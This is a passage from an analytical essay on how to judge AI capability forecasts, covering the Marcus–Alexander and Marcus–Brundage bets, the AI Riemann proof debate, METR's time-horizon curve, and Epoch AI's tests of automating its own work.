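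He also predicted, with 66% confidence, that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would make "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning problems, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. He was 40% confident that the first system most people agreed was generally intelligent would need no further paradigm shift, or fundamental change of method.

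In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to have proved anything, and called the failures "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He gave a 90% chance that AI needed a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it would need to include symbol manipulation, which means working with explicit rules and symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. He accepted two of Alexander's predictions as bets, but both depend on people agreeing that general intelligence has arrived.

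Aaronson asked Marcus to name something GPT-3 did badly that GPT-10 would also do badly without any new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and "tell us when to laugh".

Marcus's promise is a good answer to the question of what would satisfy him, but it applies only to a system that is GPT-3 made bigger. Companies also trained later models to reason at length and connected them to search engines and programs. Nobody may ever build the system he described, so he may never have to produce the video, even if AI learns to laugh at the right moments. He stated the condition in advance, so relying on it wouldn't be moving the goalposts. But it limits his prediction to one method, while most forecasts of what AI will do by 2030 cover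 whatever methods companies use.

### The bet on five pictures

Alexander had meanwhile made a bet with a reader called Vitor. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Alexander expected problems like this to go away with a few months of research. Vitor thought that they arose because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

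Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image model these five prompts:

- a library in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
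- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw people, the two agreed to allow robots instead.

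Three months later, Alexander announced that he had already won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers protested so much that Edwin Chen, who ran the AI data-labeling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They judged that Imagen had got one prompt out of five right. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the basketball was more orange than red, and the farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander accepted this and agreed to wait.

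| Date | System | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same pictures) | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In 2022 Alexander, the optimist, relaxed the standard. The terms required the pictures to be "correct in every particular", but he was willing to overlook a few errors. I doubt he did it deliberately. He wanted to win and the pictures were nearly right, so it helps to have someone else judge the results.

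The terms themselves were generous to AI, because a model only had to get one picture right in ten. If each picture has a chance *p* of being right, and the pictures are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

If each picture has only a 10% chance of being right (*p*), the chance of getting a given prompt right (*q*) is 65%, and the chance of getting three or more prompts right is 77%. So a model could have won the bet for Alexander while getting nine pictures in ten wrong. GPT-4o did much better. Alexander reports that all five of its winning pictures came on the first try, which would happen about once in 100,000 attempts for a model with a 10% chance on each.

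### Whether five pictures show mastery

Marcus responded the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that the field had made some progress, but he objected to the first sentence of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being that AI would "master image compositionality". Compositionality is, roughly, the ability to build wholes out of parts, or to understand wholes in terms of their parts. Marcus accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, saying he had proved that a model could draw certain pictures and then claimed victory on the much larger question of whether it had mastered the general skill.

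To show the difference, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour and predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

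He was right about the word "master". Success on five prompts that had been public for three years, and may have been in the training data, doesn't show that a model can draw any arrangement of objects. But Alexander's post was less one-sided than this suggests. It ended with a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, and Alexander said he couldn't prove his explanation for the failure.

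Was Marcus moving the goalposts? He hadn't made the bet, and says he stayed out of it in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. His criterion had been the general skill since at least then. But his new prompt was harder than the old ones. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, and the details are independent, it will draw a picture with four details correctly 66% of the time and one with ten details 35% of the time. So the same model could pass one of Vitor's prompts and fail Marcus's.

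Marcus also gave GPT-4o only four tries, whereas the rules of the bet would have allowed ten. A model that drew this scene correctly 20% of the time would fail all four tries 41% of the time, but succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. Since all four pictures contained similar errors, I suspect GPT-4o couldn't draw the scene, but four tries are too few to show that by the standard Alexander and Vitor had used.

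Vitor was in a different position from Marcus because he had said the problem was as hard as general intelligence and then agreed to a test of it. After losing, he could fairly say that the five prompts had been a poor test, but he would have to admit that he had chosen badly, and he would have less reason to trust his idea of what needs a world model.

Alexander was right that particular failures would keep disappearing, and that people were wrong to treat each one as a sign that the method had reached its limit. But he was too optimistic about the pace. He first expected progress to take a few months, and it took nearly three years. He had also guessed that DALL-E 3 would solve all five problems, but it solved two.

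Marcus was right that fixing the published examples wouldn't make failures hard to find, as the car wash question showed in 2026. But this was compatible with everything Alexander had predicted about the trend. The prompts Marcus needed give a rough idea of the change. In 2020, adding one trophy to two was enough to cause a failure, while by 2025 he was using dogs with five legs.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

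Marcus has since agreed to a much better test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected fast progress. On 30 December 2024, they published ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Task | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Films | Watch a new one, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
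| Novels | Read a new one and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Short biographies and obituaries | Write them to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations |
| Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Legal briefs | Write persuasive ones without inventing any cases |
| Software | Reliably write over 10,000 lines without bugs, from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert |
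| Books | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement |
| Screenplays | Write Oscar-calibre ones with little or no human involvement |
| Science | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement |
| Mathematics | Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% sure of winning. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance.

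The bet does well on both parts of the check. The tasks come from lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024, including the films and novels from his promise about GPT-10, and this time the model doesn't have to be "just bigger". Both men also agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

The standard is demanding, though. Three of the tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so Marcus would still win even if AI did the other seven perfectly. The mathematics task also became very strict when the two sides clarified it. AI must now convert all 20 test papers, and a system that could handle 95% of such papers would manage that only 36% of the time. The clarification did make the task easier in one respect, by limiting it to proofs that build on mathematics already in the software's libraries or within easy reach of it.

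A lot will depend on the judges, who have wide discretion in interpreting phrases like "Oscar-calibre". They can count a task even if nobody has built a product that does it, as long as it would be feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

The bet was still open in December 2026, with about a year left. Marcus had forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that he had been right and that perhaps no system had done any. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made that judgment before the mathematical results of 2026. Those results make the mathematics task look much more achievable, since the Riemann proof alone came with millions of lines of checkable code, but they are little evidence about screenplays.

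### Marcus on the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest test yet of whether Marcus would keep his criteria fixed. Two days after the announcement, he posted several reasons why the proof didn't mean that general intelligence had arrived. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The pair had also relied on the proof-checking program Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people had built. Biology and business have nothing like it. The proof was also 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques.

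Marcus had stated some of these criteria well in advance. The terms of the Brundage bet required "little or no human involvement" in a great discovery. In 2022 he wrote that language models would stay weak at understanding the world unless people combined them with symbolic systems. Lean is a symbolic system. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking answers would help more in mathematics than in other fields.

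The remarks about length and technique are different, because an ugly proof is still a proof, and nobody who doubted in 2024 that AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis had required a short one. Marcus didn't use these points to deny the achievement, which he called amazing, so I wouldn't say he moved the goalposts. But the proof's inelegance has little bearing on what AI will be able to do next.

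Marcus's post also omits an accusation he had made earlier. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting the ambition of having AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. Two years later, AI had helped to solve it. Marcus was not alone in being surprised, since the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof. But admitting a change of view is part of what separates learning from moving the goalposts, and Marcus could have done so in a sentence.

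Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he called an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same comparison to make the opposite point earlier in the autumn, when he called an AI proof about the equations of fluid motion "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". According to Scientific American, he meant a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. Both uses are accurate, since Deep Blue transformed chess but did little outside it.

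Others had treated the Riemann hypothesis much as Hofstadter treated chess, as a problem that only something far more powerful could solve. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Sutherland set this criterion in advance, and a machine has now met it, at least with a human's help. If disaster doesn't follow, people who agreed with him should say that a proof was a less reliable warning sign than they thought.

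Some people have already said that the problem must have been easier than everyone expected. That may be a reasonable lesson, as it was with chess, but people can say the same about any problem AI solves. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI, accepted the point and replied that it might be time to worry that finding much better AI algorithms is "easier than expected" too.

The most open change of criterion came from philosophy. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The introduction to their article calls this "a radical new definition", so they aren't moving the goalposts secretly. The value they defend is older, though, since mathematicians made similar complaints in the 1970s, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four colour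 theorem. But their definition can't rescue a forecast that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because whoever made that forecast was using the word "proof" in the old way.

### Forecasters and companies

Optimistic forecasters should face the same check. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews forecasts that came with dates, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". It rates that prediction "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Musk hadn't said what test would settle it, so he could always point to something that AI did better than any person.

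Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof-checking program as competently as he could. The definition is strange, but it made it easy to see that he had lost.

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. (These are seven famous math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a prize of $1 million each.) None did, so his forecast was false, though he had allowed a 40% chance of being wrong. De Toffoli and Duede date the first AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem to September 2026, nine months after his deadline. McLau could fairly cite that in defense of his general outlook, but it doesn't rescue the forecast, because he had named a year.

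When a forecast misses, people are tempted to blame the test. At the start of 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, was 72%. Some forecasters expected it to end the year near 90%, but it ended nearer 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* rejects the explanation that faulty questions had made higher scores impossible, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the questions.

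One forecaster went further and made predictions that could show whether progress was slower or faster than expected. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes these predictions in five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. In each area, the forecaster named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). Doing only two would suggest that progress was slower than the forecaster thought, and doing eight would suggest that it was faster. However, the forecaster relied heavily on AI models to score the predictions in August, and I would want a person to check the scores, for the same reason that Alexander needed Surge.

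Companies have more to gain from a convenient definition than forecasters do. Marcus predicted that in 2025 people would weaken the definition of general intelligence or "even try to define it in financial rather than scientific terms". OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it by whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

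A contract may need a number that accountants can check, and the companies had set this one in advance. OpenAI would be lowering the bar if it reached the figure and then told the public that it had built what the charter described, because a company could make $100 billion from a chatbot that can't do most people's jobs. It could also lose money on a chatbot that can do them.

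## What kind of failure would count against a forecast

A failure counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast implied it was unlikely. Most forecasts of AI progress allow for many failures, and for one widely used measure we can calculate roughly how many.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes. METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

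To estimate a model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post about the assumptions behind the estimates:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and the slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula is much like the Rasch model, with the log of the time horizon as the model's ability and the log of the task's length as the difficulty.

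METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By spring the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

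### How many failures the curve predicts

If a model has a 16-hour time horizon and each halving of a task's length adds 0.6 to the size of the exponent, a one-hour task is four halvings shorter than 16 hours, so the exponent is 2.4 and the chance of failure is 1/(1 + e^2.4), or about 8%. A one-minute task is about ten halvings shorter than 16 hours, so its chance of failure is about 0.3%.

| Length of task | Predicted failure rate |
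|---|---|
| 64 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 3% |
| 1 minute | 0.3% |

This model would fail about 2,600 of every million one-minute tasks, and none of those failures would be evidence against the curve. Marcus's forecast that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 could therefore be right even if the time horizon grows rapidly.

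Unlike a single failure, a 10% failure rate on a representative set of one-minute tasks would contradict the curve. If the curve is right, the model in the table has a 23% chance of failing at least one of 100 such tasks, but less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing ten or more.

Even then, the 16-hour time horizon might still hold. A model might fail at least one task in ten at every length because it misreads some instructions, yet still succeed at half of long tasks. Those failures would refute any forecast that the model could handle short tasks unsupervised, but the length of task it completes half the time could keep doubling.

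The curve also predicts how failures on easy tasks should change. If the slope stays the same and the time horizon doubles twice, from 16 to 64 hours, the failure rate on one-hour tasks should fall from 8% to under 3%. At one doubling every four months, that would take eight months. A critic could test this by giving each new model one-hour tasks of the same kind and counting the failures. If the rate stayed at 8% while the time horizon kept growing, that would count against the claim that the models are improving generally.

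The slope of 0.6 is only an illustration. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.41. With that slope and a 16-hour time horizon, a model would fail 16% of one-hour tasks and 1.7% of one-minute tasks. The failure rate for one-minute tasks is about six times the rate in the table.

### How easy failures distort the estimate

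Oddly, failures on very easy tasks lengthen METR's time horizon estimates. When METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

The reason is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. The same failures shorten the 80% time horizon, which nearly doubled, to over two hours, when METR recalculated it without them. Adding silly failures to METR's data could therefore make a model look better on the headline measure and worse on the stricter one.

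METR tried several other curves. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% time horizon by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters even more. METR used only about 230, none over 30 hours long, and a different selection could easily have halved or doubled a model's result.

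In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption that longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, then rose roughly in line with the log of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This pattern also means that the failure rates in the table fall too smoothly, and that models may fail two-minute tasks nearly as often as half-hour ones.

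Many of these errors matter more for a model's time horizon than for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the time horizons are too long by the same factor, the ratio between any two of them is still correct. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the doubling time. If more capable people timed the harder tasks, those tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest.

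### Whether the trend carries over to real work

A more serious complaint, which METR largely accepts, is that its tasks are unlike most work. Its original tasks come with clear instructions and a right answer that a program can check, and the people timed on them know nothing about the project, like new hires. Models did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the overall quality of their work. Yet people constantly share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

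In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those for research work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling.

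But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This kind of failure counts against a forecast because it covers many tasks, concerns the work people want to automate, and shows a difference in the rate of improvement as well as the level.

OpenAI's data look better at a lower standard of success. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. Nobody has shown that the slope is 0.6 for this kind of work, and a few months of data can't settle the matter. Still, both findings could be right if models' ability to finish this work some of the time is improving faster than their ability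 to finish it dependably.

### What 50 tasks can show

A critic doesn't need METR's resources to test a forecast. Suppose that a forecast implies 80% success on a certain kind of task by a certain date. On that date someone draws 50 of these tasks at random, and the best model gets 30 right, or 60%. If the forecast were correct, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance variation) would be

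$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The model fell short by 20 points, about 3.5 standard errors. A model that met the forecast would do this badly only about once in a thousand such tests. The first wrong answer was no surprise, because the forecast allowed for one failure in five, but the 20 wrong answers together are strong evidence against it.

Failures are weaker evidence against a forecast if the tasks resemble each other. Suppose a model was forecast to pass 80% of 50 tasks but passes only 60%, and the tasks come in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. The variance of the score is then three times as large as it would be for independent tasks (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3), and the shortfall shrinks from about 3.5 standard errors to two. METR's 230 tasks are also grouped, into about 80 families. A forecast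 given as a range is also harder to count against. If the range was 70% to 90%, a score of 60% is only 1.5 standard errors below its lower end, even if the tasks are independent.

Refuting the forecast also doesn't show that progress has stopped. With a slope of 0.6, the gap between 60% and 80% success equals about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon. If the time horizon is still doubling every four months, the model's successors should reach 80% about six and a half months late. To check this, the critic would have to draw another 50 tasks later.

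A complete halt would take a while to show up in METR's estimates too. If time horizons stopped growing today, a forecast that they double every four months would be too high by a factor of two after four months, which is within the usual uncertainty of a single estimate. After a year, the forecast would be too high by a factor of eight and hard to defend.

### Chan's conditions for a serious critique

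Some critics think the present approach faces a limit it won't get past, not just a delay. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who reproduced part of Apple's puzzle study in 2025, set out what a good argument for such a limit would need.

An argument that AI capabilities face a limit should rest on strong empirical trends, or on theory that applies to real systems, since many past results on toy problems didn't generalize. It should also address the abilities that make people optimistic, such as writing code and acting as software agents, and explain why the limit will matter despite them. Finally, it should give a reason to expect that researchers won't overcome the limit, since they have overcome so many earlier failures.

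For the last condition, Chan asks critics for a reason, not a proof. They may find this unfair because nobody can foresee every possible repair, but giving a reason doesn't require that. Forecasters need a reason too, because they are assuming that the repairs will keep coming. Chan also said that some findings might change his mind, including one that models' reliability had stopped improving far below the human level.

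### Failures that grow with scale

If larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones, making models even larger looks like a poor fix. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to find such tasks, and 11 entries won prizes. One winning entry asked models to write a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplied the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder", presumably because they had learned the saying better.

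The 11 tasks met Chan's first condition, since each showed a trend across several sizes of model. But when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the tasks on larger models, scores kept falling on only four. On six of the others, scores fell and then rose. Extending the downward trend would therefore have given the wrong forecast for most of the tasks. A plausible explanation is that small models answer more or less at random, medium-sized ones have learned enough to follow the misleading pattern, and large ones have learned enough to follow the instruction instead.

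Failures that persist without growing are easier to find. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests by adding, for example, typing errors, irrelevant facts or contradictory instructions. Some versions had no answer because they left out necessary information or contained an impossible premise. The four models tested had different weaknesses, but all broke down when given contradictory instructions and tended to calculate an answer to problems with an impossible premise.

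Conflicting instructions are relevant to Chan's second condition because a software agent has to read web pages and emails that may tell it to do something its user doesn't want. However, the four models included o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which were old or small by the standards of 2026. A weakness that strong and weak models share may well survive in the next generation, but finding out requires testing that generation. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues gave models requests that could not work, and newer versions of Claude and GPT did somewhat better than their predecessors.

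### Proofs of what a network cannot do

Theory could in principle give critics what they want, because a proof covers models that nobody has built yet. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the limits of perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. The simplest kind takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > b$$

No choice of the numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* makes the network output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, *b* can't be negative. To output 1 when only one input is 1, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *b*. Since *b* isn't negative, their sum is also greater than *b*, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

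The proof is still correct, but it applies only to networks with a single layer. Adding another layer solves the problem, and today's networks have many layers.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which put each token through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this restricts what a transformer can work out if it has to answer immediately. One example is tracking five cups on a table through a list of swaps. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can work out where each cup ends up for lists of every length.

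But the restriction applies only when the model answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, if it first writes enough intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write down the cups' positions after each swap, and a model with access to Python can write a short program to track them.

This escape isn't guaranteed, because the second proof shows only that suitable transformers exist, not that training will produce them, and models can still make mistakes over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Even so, the proofs about single answers meet only the first half of Chan's conditions, because they cover systems more restricted than those companies sell. To count against a forecast for 2028, a proof would have to cover a model together with its tools, on tasks of a size that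 people care about. Proofs that no computer program can solve a problem do cover such systems, but they don't show how AI compares with people, who can't reliably solve those problems either.

### Reliability that lags behind accuracy

In 2026, researchers at Princeton University reported that the average accuracy of AI agents had improved much faster than their reliability. Reliability includes whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether it still performs well when the wording changes slightly.

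Average accuracy can rise while reliability falls. For example, an old model might always succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 40, while a new one has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. The average has risen from 60% to 80%, but the share of tasks a model can be expected to complete five times in a row has fallen from 60% to 33% (0.8⁵). A business that wants a model to handle its accounts unsupervised might prefer the old one.

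Of the candidates here, slow progress on reliability comes closest to meeting Chan's conditions. The trend has been measured over successive models, and it concerns agents, the systems that many optimists expect to automate work. But so far there is no explanation of why reliability should stay behind. Companies have strong incentives to improve it, and voting among repeated answers has already turned unreliable steps into a reliable million-step solution of the Tower of Hanoi.

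METR reports that its 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It does not publish a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. On the curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour time horizon at 50% success has a time horizon of just under five minutes at 99%. If the slope stays the same, the 99% time horizon will double as fast as the 50% one and reach an hour in about 15 months. If the slope gets flatter with each new model, it could take far longer. A steadily flattening slope would count against forecasts of unsupervised work, even if the 50% time horizon kept doubling on schedule.

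### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, produced some of the best failure evidence of 2026 by trying to automate its own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the group did this because benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models with the tests in mind. In February, a senior researcher at Epoch had tried to hand over some of his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

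The larger test, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch chose tasks that its staff do regularly, so the test avoids the flaw of tests built from a model's own errors. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each achieved 65% of what the graders were looking for.

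Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the next round, from November. It again covered six models, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models, though, matched a contractor's work in analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

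These results refute any forecast that AI would be able to do Epoch's work unaided by November 2026. They are weaker evidence about how far off that is. A model able to meet Epoch's standard on 24% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of failing all 11. One weak step can also spoil a whole task, so a model's average score can rise for a long time before it completes any task to that standard. Claude Fable's average score was 17 points higher in November than its predecessor's in October, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

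The pattern of faults is more troubling for forecasters than the zero. Poor judgment about which findings matter could spoil work in many jobs, and a model that prefers its own inferior output will be bad at correcting itself. METR's November assessment found similar weaknesses. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, so there is at least some reason to think that judgment will keep lagging.

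Epoch is a small research organization whose staff do unusual work, so a company that processes insurance claims might get quite different results. But any employer could use the same method by choosing tasks its employees actually do, judging the models' work by the standard it already applies to employees, and repeating the test for each new generation of models.

### Forecasts that were too slow

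Evidence of failure also has to be weighed against the record of past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

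| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, for programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

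Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a great unsolved problem was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar experience by a forecaster who now works at METR. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within two months, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and her forecast already looked too cautious to her. By November, GPT-6 Astra had come close to the top of her range, 40 hours, which is about a working week.

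Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress ran at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress that many people dismissed as extreme. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

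Todd traces many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When the underlying improvement is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial.

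The four misses in the table are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. Most of them may come from the same mistake, which was failing to anticipate the faster rate of progress. The choice of measures also affects the result, because three of the four come from mathematics and software, where progress has been fastest. Even so, people who had lowered their forecasts in 2025 because of a chatbot's latest foolish answer would have been further from the truth on all four.

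### Why a good record may not last

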